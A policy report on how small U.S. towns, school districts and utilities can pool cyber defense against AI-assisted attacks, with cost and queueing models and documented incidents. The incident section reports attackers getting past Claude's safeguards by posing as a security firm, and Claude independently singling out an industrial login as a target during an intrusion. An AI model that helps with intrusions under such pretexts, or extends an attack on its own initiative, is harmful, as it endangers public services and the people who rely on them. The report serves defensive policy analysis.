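# Pooling cyber defense among small public agencies against automated attacks

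## Why can small public agencies not defend themselves alone?

Pooling cyber defense means that several agencies pay for, staff or lend defensive capacity that none could sustain alone. The agencies that need it most are towns, counties, school districts, publicly owned utilities and special districts (local bodies that run a particular service, such as fire protection or a library) with little or no security staff. These small agencies treat drinking water, send out ambulances, keep court and tax records and pay teachers, mostly with computers that outsiders can reach through the internet. Criminals break into those computers for ransom. Groups with ties to foreign governments have also broken into some of them, in at least one case disrupting a water system's pumps.

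### How many there are, and how small

In a count for the Census Bureau, Silva and Wintemute (2026, *Government Organization Summary Report*) found 91,438 local governments in the United States in 2025: 3,031 counties, 19,489 municipalities, 16,184 townships, 12,535 independent school districts and 40,199 special districts. Special districts account for all the growth since 2022. Another 1,318 school systems belong to a county, city or other parent government, so there are 13,853 school systems in total.

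Most U.S. cities and towns are small. In 2024, 14,603 of 19,479 incorporated places had fewer than 5,000 residents, and only 817 had 50,000 or more (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025). Many school districts are small too, with 6,204 of 13,349 regular districts enrolling fewer than 1,000 students in 2019–20, according to the National Center for Education Statistics table *Number and percentage distribution of regular public school districts and students*.

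Water systems are the extreme case. The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same homes all year, and 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). These roughly 40,000 small systems supply about 7% of the people community systems serve, an average of fewer than 600 per system. Some are private companies, and many of the public ones belong to towns the Census Bureau has already counted, so the number of systems cannot simply be added to the Bureau's total.

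The same figures also support an argument for protecting large agencies first when money is limited. Most agencies are small, but most people get their services from a large one. Water systems that serve 10,000 people or more are under a tenth of the total but supply 84% of customers, and the 288 largest school districts teach more than a third of students. Federal drinking-water law takes roughly this approach. Systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and write emergency plans, while both steps are voluntary for smaller systems. The Congressional Research Service gives two reasons, that an outage at a large system would harm more people and that large systems can afford specialists. The first reason holds only to the extent that trouble at a small system does not spread beyond it.

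### What defense consists of

Much of cyber defense is dull work that never ends. Software makers keep finding flaws in their products and issuing patches to correct them, and someone at the agency has to install the patches on every machine, which requires knowing what machines the agency has. Until that happens, anyone who has learned of the flaw can use it. Patching is part of what specialists call cyber hygiene, along with habits such as changing the password that came with a device. Hinchman (2026) reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), that federal field staff saw the lack of basic hygiene as a significant challenge for water and wastewater systems. Old equipment is part of the problem, because many utilities run pumps and valves with control systems that predate the present threat and cannot work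 with modern security software. Replacing these systems takes capital that a small utility may not have, and complying with clean-water rules draws on the same money.

Monitoring means watching for intruders. Programs on the agency's computers and network record activity and raise an alert when something looks odd, such as a clerk's account logging in from abroad at night. Somebody then has to decide whether the alert matters. Software, increasingly AI, can sort the alerts, but they protect the agency only if someone acts on them.

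Once an intrusion is confirmed, responders cut infected machines off from the rest, lock stolen accounts and work out how the attacker got in. Recovery usually takes longer. Staff rebuild machines and restore data from any backups the attacker did not reach. After a ransomware attack, in which the attacker's software locks an agency out of its systems or data until it pays, recovery may be most of the work. In the meantime, people work by hand. Hinchman describes ransomware attacks on water and wastewater systems in California, New Jersey and Nevada that forced operators to run them manually for a time. Hinchman also describes a November 2023 intrusion by a group with ties to Iran, after which workers at a Pennsylvania water system halted pumping at one station and ran the system by hand.

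Remediation means fixing a weakness or cleaning up after an intrusion. Outsiders can detect a problem remotely and warn the town, but remediation usually requires someone with a password and the authority to take a machine out of service.

### Who does the work

Often one person handles security for a small public agency. The usual staffing figure comes from the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024), which summarizes the 2023 round of a voluntary assessment of state, local, tribal and territorial bodies. Of the 4,210 organizations that took part, 80% reported fewer than five dedicated security employees. That could mean anything from none to four, and the participants included state agencies. An agency with nobody to fill in the questionnaire is also unlikely to have volunteered, so the smallest bodies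 are probably worse off than the figure suggests.

In the same round, about 30% of local governments did no security work or did it only informally, according to StateScoop's *Local governments need more cyber funding, report finds*, and 35% met the review's benchmark, compared with 46% of state governments. Tyler Scarlotta, who manages member programs at the Center for Internet Security, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have a single technology or security employee, who spends the day on routine tasks. By contrast, a survey by NASCIO (2024), the association of state chief information officers, found that 4% of state security chiefs had fewer than five security staff, down from 16% in 2020.

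Many state and local bodies spend less than $100,000 a year on cybersecurity and some have no budget for it, according to Help Net Security's *Local governments struggle to defend critical infrastructure as threats grow*. Most cannot borrow or make a large emergency purchase. A $100,000 budget might pay for one experienced specialist, who would cover about 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

People in the field use "cyber poverty line" to mean the level of money and skill below which an organization cannot adequately protect itself. The term is a figure of speech, not a measured threshold. A related phrase, "target rich, resource poor", describes organizations that are important enough to be worth attacking but too poor to do much about it. CyberScoop's *Cyber experts call for supercharging volunteer network to protect community organizations* applies it to hospitals, schools, utilities and municipal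 governments.

Grants alone would not solve the problem, which strengthens the case for pooling. Specialists can earn more at large companies and large governments, so a rural county with a grant may still fail to hire. Some of the work also barely shrinks with the size of the agency. A town with forty computers needs fewer patches than a city with four thousand, but an intruder can break into either one on a Sunday night, and each needs somebody who knows what to do. Sarah Powazek and Grace Menna, whose report for the volunteer group Cyber Resilience Corps prompted CyberScoop's article, conclude that small organizations should share responsibility for security with more capable ones. They compare security to cars, which people drive safely without understanding the engine. The comparison supports shared services and volunteers, but it supports safer products at least as well. Powazek and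 Menna ask for those too, and a town would need less help from its neighbors if the software it bought were harder to break into.

Larger water systems can also have serious weaknesses. In 2024, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed 1,062 systems that each serve 50,000 people or more and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those 97 supply about 26.6 million people.

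### What state security chiefs think

State security chiefs have become much less confident that their states are protected from cyberthreats. The biennial *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* surveyed chief information security officers and received responses from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. When asked "How confident are you that your state's information assets are protected from cyberthreats?", 22% were "extremely" or "very confident", down from 48% in 2022.

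State security chiefs are less confident in the public bodies below them. In 2022, 35% were not very confident or not confident at all in the security of information held by local government and public higher education. In 2026, 63% were. The figure depends a good deal on the question. When NASCIO and Deloitte asked about the cybersecurity practices of local governments alone, 45% of the chiefs were "somewhat confident", 43% were "not very confident" and none were "very confident".

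These are opinions, and the chiefs have an interest in larger budgets, so the fall is weak evidence about how many intrusions succeed. The fall is also hard to attribute to AI. The chiefs often mention AI-enabled attacks in their comments, yet the share who rated such attacks a serious threat for the coming year fell from 71% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while concern about breaches through contractors and suppliers rose to 78%. Money may be as much of a cause as AI. Sixteen percent reported a budget cut, compared with none in 2024, and 65% named aging systems among their top barriers.

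### Why a town's outage reaches its neighbors

Tennessee's witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that no statute requires the state to support local governments, but it does so because "risk in one jurisdiction creates risk for the entire state".

One reason small public agencies cannot defend themselves alone is that their computers are connected to other agencies' systems. NASCIO and Deloitte give the example of a state benefit system that counties administer. A county clerk needs access to the state's records, so an intruder who takes over the clerk's account may get the same access. They describe this as a possibility and don't say how often it has happened.

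Shared services can also spread the effects of an attack. People cross town lines for work, court and hospital care, and police and fire crews cross them to help. ITIF's *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes the 2023 attack on Dallas, which disrupted police, fire and court systems and exposed the data of 30,000 residents. Dallas is a large city with far more staff than the agencies discussed here, but an outage at a county dispatch center that answers calls for a dozen towns would similarly disrupt service across those towns.

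The case is more mixed for water. The Congressional Research Service points out that water systems, unlike electricity networks, mostly do not connect to one another, so an attack on one would cut off a single community. Hinchman stresses that hospitals need water to treat patients and power plants need it for steam and cooling. Both can be right, because the water loss stays within the town while patients its hospital turns away go elsewhere. How far the effects of an outage spread therefore depends on which facilities the town has, and a population threshold such as 3,300 is a poor guide to that.

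### What agencies can share

Some arrangements lend people in an emergency. Under a mutual-aid compact, agencies agree in advance who pays and who is liable when one sends staff or equipment to another. Several states also organize a cyber corps of vetted volunteers who help local bodies prepare for attacks and recover from them. Both provide surge capacity, meaning extra help that arrives when the work exceeds normal staffing and leaves afterward. This help suits response and recovery but does much less for routine work such as installing patches.

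Other arrangements share information through a center, often called an ISAC, that collects threat reports from its members and sends back warnings, so that an attack on one county can put others on guard. Sending a warning to one more member costs almost nothing, but its value depends on whether that member has someone who can act on it. Some years ago, the National Governors Association argued that states and localities needed to go beyond sharing information.

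A permanent service does part of the work itself. In a shared security operations center, one team monitors the networks of many agencies every day and responds to alerts for them. States also offer local governments protective software for their computers and joint contracts for security tools. The agency gets help from staff it could not hire on its own, but it must give outsiders ongoing access to see its network and sometimes to change it. The categories overlap, since an information-sharing center may also monitor its members' networks.

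### Who the main actors are

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the main federal contact for states and localities on cyber defense. It offers warnings, free tools and direct assistance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in the same department, runs federal disaster aid and administers the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program with CISA. EPA leads on water. Hinchman notes that federal efforts to improve cybersecurity in that sector rely on voluntary partnership.

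The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments. CISA paid for much of that work until it ended its agreement with the nonprofit in 2025, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), and MS-ISAC now charges for membership. Reflecting this change, the share of surveyed security chiefs who counted MS-ISAC as part of their state's response to a cyber incident fell from 57% in 2024 to 24% in 2026.

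That leaves more to the states, which differ widely in what they are willing and legally able to do. In the ambitious version, called "whole-of-state" cybersecurity, a state government supports bodies outside itself, such as towns, schools and hospitals. Some local officials welcome the help, particularly when the state pays, while others would rather keep their independence. NASCIO and Deloitte found that 88% of states have a security operations center for their own agencies. Only about a fifth of the state security chiefs said their state was moving ahead, fully or partly, with a whole-of-state approach, and six took part in a regional center shared by several organizations.

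## What do automated attacks change for small agencies?

Small public agencies already struggled when attackers had to do most of the work by hand. In an automated attack, software does much of that work, increasingly through AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. This could make small targets worth attacking, leave defenders less time to react and put many agencies in trouble at once. Investigators have documented several attacks that involved AI, but the evidence for its use is much stronger in some cases than in others, and few of the known victims were small.

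How attackers use AI also matters. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 investigation for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu distinguishes attacks in which a model writes malicious software, helps human engineers build their tools, or runs the intrusion by choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting. Only a model that runs the intrusion replaces the person who would otherwise carry it out.

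### Attacks with confirmed AI use

The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic, which makes Claude, detected in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies worldwide. Some of the break-ins succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm running defensive tests, and Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Anthropic has an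 interest in how the misuse of its own product is described, but it could also see model activity that the victims could not.

A campaign against Mexican government bodies from December 2025 to February 2026 hit targets closer to the agencies this report covers. Gambit Security, which uncovered it, asked Dragos, a specialist in industrial systems, to examine the intrusion at a municipal water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos analyzed 350 files and other traces, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026). The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and solve problems along the way, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the victims' data, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*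 ("OT" is operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment). Dragos considered the tools neither sophisticated nor novel, but its analysts were struck that Claude assembled and revised them in hours, when the work would otherwise have taken days or weeks.

The attacker never reached the utility's control systems. While mapping the internal network, Claude found the login page of a system close to the industrial equipment. Nobody had asked it to look for one, but it recommended the page as a priority target. It then ran two rounds of automated password guessing, both of which failed, and the attacker moved on to stealing data. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports no further evidence that the attacker breached the industrial side. So the attacker got industrial knowledge from a general-purpose model, but a password that was not on Claude's lists was apparently enough to block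 the attempt. Dragos also cautioned that adversaries at the time could not attack industrial systems with AI agents acting on their own.

Criminals have used AI in cruder ways too. In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Federal field staff find the same gaps at water utilities. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen AI agents that the security company discovered inside a customer's network in May 2026, writing malicious software and testing it against common protective products. The operator later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. States buy this kind of protective software for their towns, so better ways to evade it could weaken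 many agencies' defenses.

### A school attack with signs of AI

In September 2026 a criminal working with the 3AM ransomware group broke into a UK school. It was one of several schools in an estate with separate networks, and the attacker used ordinary Windows tools to link those networks and reach other schools. According to Baciu, a person apparently directed some parts of the attack while a model ran others, and it was the first attack of this kind that Bitdefender has investigated.

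Most of the evidence is timing. When a command failed, the attacker tried again after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the new version changed one detail or everything. One complete rewrite with a different tool took 47 seconds, about as long as the small correction before it. Moving to a new task took minutes, the pace of a person reading results and deciding what to do. The commands also included a call to the backup software that did not match the manufacturer's documentation, a mistake typical of a model writing from memory.

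Baciu infers from this that a person chose the tasks while a model handled the retries. The inference is good, but Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so its investigators cannot name the model or rule out that a person was copying commands and results back and forth. Either way, the attack left traces that a defender could have noticed. Linking two networks is rare at a school, and an alert for it costs little if someone is there to read it.

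### The water attacks of summer 2026

The attacks that hit the largest number of small agencies also have the weakest evidence of AI use. In late July 2026, water utilities in at least seven states reported intrusions to the FBI. Attackers had reached programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, through direct connections to the internet. They changed the devices' addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and lost water pressure among the effects. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

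CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July, in at least 12 states, and reported no significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Some residents did have to boil their water. The states included Georgia, New Jersey and Alabama, although people often describe the wave as Midwestern. Minnesota had more than 30 of the cases, and at the end of July investigators had not publicly blamed anyone, according to a news digest from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University.

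The FBI, EPA and CISA did not mention AI in their July 30 warnings. Three weeks later, five federal agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens industrial controllers that used AI-generated attack scripts disguised as monitoring tools. They described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing center, summarizes the five agencies' warning. The July attackers had hit Rockwell Automation controllers, and the FBI had seen their behavior only on those.

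Press accounts tend to conflate the campaign that used an AI-generated script with the July water attacks. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) says the script targeted a type of device that played a key role in the water attacks, which is true of controllers in general. The summary line of *As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning* (Shea, 2026) says attackers are using AI to "turbocharge" their campaigns against Midwestern communities. The same people may be behind both campaigns, but the public evidence supports only a suspicion that AI was used in the July attacks. The attackers may not have needed it, since resetting a controller that anyone can reach from the internet takes little skill.

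### The claim about 84% of ransomware attacks

In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, citing Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, an annual study by a company that sells protection for login systems. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security staff at organizations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026). As the text of the CBS article makes clear, the 84% is a share of surveyed victims, not of attacks. The two shares can differ considerably because 69% of those organizations had suffered more than one successful attack within a year.

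Semperis's 84% figure may be the sum of two others on its summary page. There, 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and 44% had attackers exploit their own AI agents or systems. Adding the two assumes that no organization belonged to both groups, which seems unlikely. The 44% also doesn't measure attackers' use of AI, since a person can exploit a victim's AI system by hand.

Nobody has a sound estimate of the true share of automated attacks. The nearest figure, 40%, depends on what victims believe about their attackers. Bitdefender's investigators had detailed records of the school intrusion and still could not be certain. Other surveys have the same weakness. Proofpoint (2026), another security company, found that 65% of organizations affected by ransomware thought AI had made the attacks more effective. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80%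 of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that specialists criticized as hype an earlier claim, by researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks.

The rise in AI-enabled attacks is less disputed. In February, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found that such attacks nearly doubled in a year. Part of the reported increase may come from analysts getting better at recognizing AI.

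### What models can do, and how fast flaws appear

Testing models directly avoids having to guess what an attacker used. Researchers at UC Berkeley gave models 898 known, real-world software flaws and counted how many each could exploit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%), according to the essay *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026). Its author directs a Berkeley cybersecurity center and argues for more volunteer help. The results are from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so the scores probably understate what a model can do now.

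Both models failed on more than four in five flaws, and this kind of test leaves out much of a real intrusion, such as finding the victim and staying unnoticed. But known flaws are the right thing to test for towns, because an agency that is behind on its patches is safe only as long as nobody has both the skill and the inclination to write a working attack. A model that can write one for even a sixth of known flaws removes much of the need for skill.

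Monthly disclosures of software flaws roughly quadrupled in a year, from about 4,274 in October 2025 to 17,060 in October 2026, according to Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, interviewed in *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026). Rose attributes the rise to more people looking for flaws with better tools, not to software suddenly getting worse. Many of these people work for the companies that will fix what they find.

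Rose adds that about 90% of the disclosed flaws are not practically exploitable. That leaves about 1,700 that are for October 2026, or 55 a day. Any one town uses only a fraction of the affected products, so its list is much shorter, but somebody has to work out which flaws belong on it. Rose points out that each disclosure becomes one more patch to track, test and install.

Identity problems, such as stolen logins, are a more common way in than unpatched flaws. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) traced 67% of the root causes in 661 incidents to them and found that a second login step was missing where it mattered in 59% of cases. An agency with time for only one improvement should probably start with its logins.

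### Small agencies become worth attacking

A criminal has reason to attack when the chance of success multiplied by the expected payment exceeds the cost of trying. In a hypothetical case where a town would pay $30,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds, an attempt is worth $3,000 on average. If each attempt takes $10,000 worth of skilled labor, attacking the town loses money, but if AI cuts the labor to $1,000, it becomes profitable. A fall in cost therefore matters most to agencies with little to steal, because large cities were already worth attacking at the higher cost.

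The cases support the claim that attacks now take less labor. The attacker who targeted Monterrey got tools in hours that used to take days or weeks, and the attacker in the February 2026 case used commercial AI services to make up for low skill. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers of industrial equipment once had to obtain the devices or study their manuals. AI now shortens that preparation. However, none of the investigators published a cost per target, and AI may help less with other parts of the attackers' business, such as negotiating with victims.

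The cases do not show that cheaper attacks have drawn criminals toward small agencies. The spies of 2025 picked targets that were valuable to a government, and Monterrey is one of Mexico's largest cities. The UK schools are the closest match. CISA warned in July that attackers were targeting water entities of all sizes, but being small offered little protection even before AI, because attackers have long been able to scan the internet for vulnerable equipment, whoever owns it. Federal agencies described this method in their August warning about Siemens controllers (Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*). It is plausible that AI makes small agencies more attractive targets, but this is an inference.

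### Defenders get less time

Investigators have measured faster steps within an attack. The pace of the UK school intrusion would allow 35 to 90 retries an hour, and a model can continue tedious work overnight without a break. The investigators did not measure whether the whole attack, from first entry to locked files, was faster than a person would have been. In the school case, a human still seems to have paused for minutes between tasks.

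Faster attacks would matter a good deal at an agency with one security employee. If that person leaves at five on Friday and returns at eight on Monday, the network goes unwatched for 63 hours. An intruder who needs several days will still be at work on Monday, when somebody might notice, but one who needs several hours can finish by Saturday morning. A town that does no monitoring and learns of an attack when its screens lock loses little when the attack speeds up. Faster attacks mainly hurt agencies that had some chance of catching the intruder, including those that rely on an outside team for monitoring. Defenders also have AI, which may win back some of the time.

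Agencies also have less time to install patches if models can turn a flaw into a working attack soon after its disclosure. The Berkeley test suggests that they sometimes can. But it counted successful attacks and did not measure how long the models took, so any estimate of how much time towns have lost is an inference.

### Many agencies in trouble at once

The cases are the clearest evidence of this change, but they provide the least evidence about whether AI caused it. Attackers targeted more than 100 water systems in one month, with no confirmed use of AI. In May 2026, according to Cleaveland, criminals exploited a flaw in Canvas, a program that schools use for coursework, and disrupted classrooms at more than 8,000 schools, colleges and universities. Cleaveland does not attribute that attack to AI either. A common shock, which is one event that hits many members of a group at once, requires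 only a shared weakness.

AI could remove attackers' need for that shared weakness. Breaking into thirty differently built networks used to require enough skilled people to work on each one. The 2025 espionage campaign is the best evidence that a model can take over most of that work, because its targets ranged from chemical manufacturers to government agencies. But it was a single campaign by a state-backed group, and only some of its attempts succeeded. Nobody has yet documented an attacker using AI to break into the networks of dozens of unrelated towns in the same week.

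For now, shared equipment and contractors are the more likely cause of many small agencies failing at once, and they also affect how often a pool of helpers would get more calls than it can answer. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker who succeeded against one customer had a better chance against the next. Small utilities use such contractors because they have no engineers on staff. Utilities may have no record of some connections, since, according to CISA, the exposed equipment included cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed without documenting them.

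## When does pooling add capacity, and when does everyone need help at once?

Pooling adds capacity when one person's work can serve many agencies, or when members need the same specialists at different times. It adds much less when one event sends many members to those specialists in the same week. Economists have also explained why agencies that would gain from a pool may still decline to pay for it.

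### The cost of one monitoring seat

Staffing one analyst seat day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, takes 5.15 people if each works 1,700 hours after holidays, sick leave and training. The median US analyst earned $129,180 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. At that wage, one seat costs about $666,000 a year before benefits, software or a supervisor, which is several times what many state and local bodies spend on all their security.

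Split among 100 agencies, the same seat costs each about $6,700. Most of the saving comes from the first few members. Ten agencies would pay $66,600 each, while expanding the pool from 100 members to 1,000 would save each member only another $6,000. Towns may also pay analysts less than the national median wage, which mostly reflects private employers. At $75,090, the 10th-percentile wage for analysts, the seat would cost $387,000, or about $3,900 for each of 100 agencies.

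An analyst who watches 100 networks has about 14 minutes a day for each. That is plenty if software discards nearly all the alerts, but far too little if every agency produces several that need investigation. Pooling also saves work only on monitoring, because the work of patching and rebuilding machines grows with the number of members.

One shared team may also detect attacks that a hundred separate analysts would miss. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an organization that defends N separate systems with a fixed amount of analysts' attention. The attacker's relative advantage is proportional to N/(1 + γ(N − 1)), where γ measures how much evidence from one system helps analysts detect attacks on the others. If a shared security operations center counts as one organization with 100 networks, this factor is 100 when γ is 0, about 9 when γ is 0.1, and 1 when γ is 1. So even a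 γ of 0.1 removes most of the disadvantage of defending so many networks. However, the paper treats γ as given, and nobody has measured it for a group of towns.

### A small team for many agencies

Pooled response teams, by contrast, save money because incidents are rare at any one agency. In an illustrative pool of 100 agencies, each has a 1% chance of an incident in any week, so the pool averages one incident a week. One team can handle three incidents at once, and each takes a week. If incidents are independent, meaning that an incident at one agency doesn't change the chance of one at another, 37% of weeks have no incidents, 37% have one, 18% have two and 6% have three. In about 1.8% of weeks, four or more agencies need help and the team is overwhelmed.

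The expected number of unmet incidents, those that arrive when the team is full, is about 0.022 per week, or one every 45 weeks. With three places, the team does nearly as much as a hundred separate responders, one at each agency. This is risk pooling, the principle behind fire insurance, and it depends on the agencies not all needing help at once.

### What a common shock does to the same team

If there is also a 1% chance each week of a common shock that hits 30 of the 100 agencies, the average number of unmet incidents rises to about 0.30 a week. That is about thirteen times as many as before, although the average number of incidents rises by only 30%. The other 70 agencies still have their ordinary incidents, so about 30.7 agencies need help in a shock week and 27.7 of them go without. Multiplying 27.7 by the 1% chance gives 0.277 unmet incidents a week, and the ordinary weeks add 0.022.

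The table compares this with a pool in which every agency's ordinary risk doubles but incidents stay independent. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Case | Average incidents a week | Weeks in which the team is overwhelmed | Unmet incidents a week | Places needed to cut unmet incidents to about 0.022 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% risk | 1.0 | 1.8% | 0.022 | 3 |
| Independent, 2% risk | 2.0 | 14% | 0.21 | 5 |
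| 1% risk plus common shock | 1.3 | 2.8% | 0.30 | 29 |

If AI makes attacks cheaper and ordinary incidents twice as common, the pool falls badly behind, but two more positions on the team would fix this. The common shock, when everyone needs help at once, overwhelms the team in far fewer weeks, but meeting it would take 26 more positions, nearly all of them idle in almost every week. No group of towns will pay for that, so the pool would need surge capacity from somewhere else.

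The pool is still worth having, since the team handles about 77% of all incidents even with the common shock included, down from 98% without it. But the model favors the team in one respect, because it drops unhandled incidents at the end of each week. If those incidents carry over instead, a team that finishes three a week while one new incident arrives needs about 14 weeks to catch up.

A larger pool does not necessarily help. Suppose the membership and the team both grow tenfold, to 1,000 agencies and 30 places. Independent incidents then almost never overwhelm the team. But if the shock still hits 30% of members, 277 agencies go without help in a shock week, and the average agency's chance of being left waiting barely falls, from 0.30% to 0.28% a week. If the shock hits only the original 30 agencies, because the new members use different software and contractors, that chance falls to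 about 0.01%. The choice of members therefore matters more than their number. However, a pool saves money on monitoring seats by giving everyone the same tools, which may have the same flaws.

Insurers have the same problem. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes a 2005 model by Rainer Böhme in which one random factor represents a weakness that all policyholders share. The common shock above is a crude version of that idea. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites later work by Böhme and Gaurav Kataria, who argued that correlation between firms makes cyber risk hard to pool.

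How often common shocks hit small public agencies is unknown, so the thirteenfold figure is only as reliable as its inputs. The 2026 attacks on water systems suggest that a 1% chance of a shock each week, or about one shock every two years, is plausible.

### Who pays for a warning?

Any number of agencies can use the same warning in the same week, but a response team can only help so many. Shared information is therefore most useful when too many agencies need help at once for shared responders to be much use. However, agencies can free ride, benefiting from warnings they didn't help produce or pay for.

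Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analyze two firms that can share what they learn from their security spending. To illustrate their equations, suppose that towns A and B would each spend $10,000 alone, and that when they share, half of what each spends also protects the other. Each can then spend $6,667 and be as safe as before, because its neighbor's spending supplies the other $3,333 of protection. But if A stops sharing while B continues, A can cut its budget to $5,000 without becoming less safe, and B has to go back to $10,000. B has the same incentive to stop sharing, and if both stop, each spends $10,000 again.

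Gordon and colleagues conclude from a more general version that, without added incentives, the only equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing course alone) is no sharing at all. This is slightly too strong, because in their model a firm whose partner shares nothing neither gains nor loses by sharing, so one firm sharing while the other only takes is also stable. Enforced sharing doesn't always make firms safer, either. In one of their examples, a firm responds to its partner's help by spending less, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, though its total expected costs fall.

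The result assumes that firms care only about expected costs and that each can see how much the other shares before setting its budget. It can apply to towns because it does not assume that firms compete for customers, but it fits the smallest towns badly. A town that spends nothing on security has no budget to cut and nothing to share, so the center loses little when the town does not share.

Evidence on actual sharing partly fits the theory. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents notified nobody after a security incident and fewer than 10% notified an information-sharing center. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* notes that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity can also discourage firms from sharing information.

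Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary CISA service through which members' computers exchange technical signs of attack, provides a better check. In 2024 one company supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG). In 2022 a federal participant that had contributed about 9 million indicators left, and the total shared in a year fell from 9.9 million to 0.8 million. Free riding would produce this pattern of one giver and many takers. But it doesn't explain why the number of participants also fell, from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, because free riders would stay and keep taking. The inspector general blames weak outreach by CISA. Perhaps the indicators were also not worth the trouble of connecting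 to the service.

### What this predicts for voluntary dues

Dues raise the same problem. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian studies a case in which protection depends on the sum of everyone's contributions and nobody can be excluded from it. When members differ, the one with the most to gain per dollar pays for everything and the rest pay nothing. When members are identical, the total stays the same however many join, so 100 identical towns would together raise no more than one would have paid alone, even though the amount worth spending rises with each new member.

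The prediction is so stark because the members in Varian's model consider only their own costs and benefits, and because none of them can be shut out. A pool can shut out a town that has not paid by declining to monitor its network, which makes dues for monitoring more like a price than a donation. A pool can also restrict warnings to members, but one clerk can forward a warning to the next county. Agencies should therefore be more likely to keep paying for monitoring than for warnings. Even monitoring dues remain fragile, because the cost of the seat is fixed. If half of the 100 agencies leave, the share for those that stay doubles to about $13,300, which gives more of them a reason to leave.

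Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the losses that the others suffer, minus a fixed sum. This would give every member a reason to share information fully, but the center would have to verify everyone's losses, and a town that has just paid for its own recovery would probably object to paying for its neighbor's. They also mention variable fees, subsidized insurance and regulation. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013), a working paper on the financial sector's information-sharing center, finds that the membership rules of many such bodies can lead to free riding or to no sharing, and proposes adding an insurance option.

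Others conclude that government has to pay or coordinate. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, call federal coordination economically necessary because no organization captures the full benefit of its own security. This shows that voluntary funding will be too low, but public funding may not be steady either, as MS-ISAC's members have found. Dykstra and Yurcik also point out that nobody knows how many breaches happen in a year, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

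### When the weakest member sets the level

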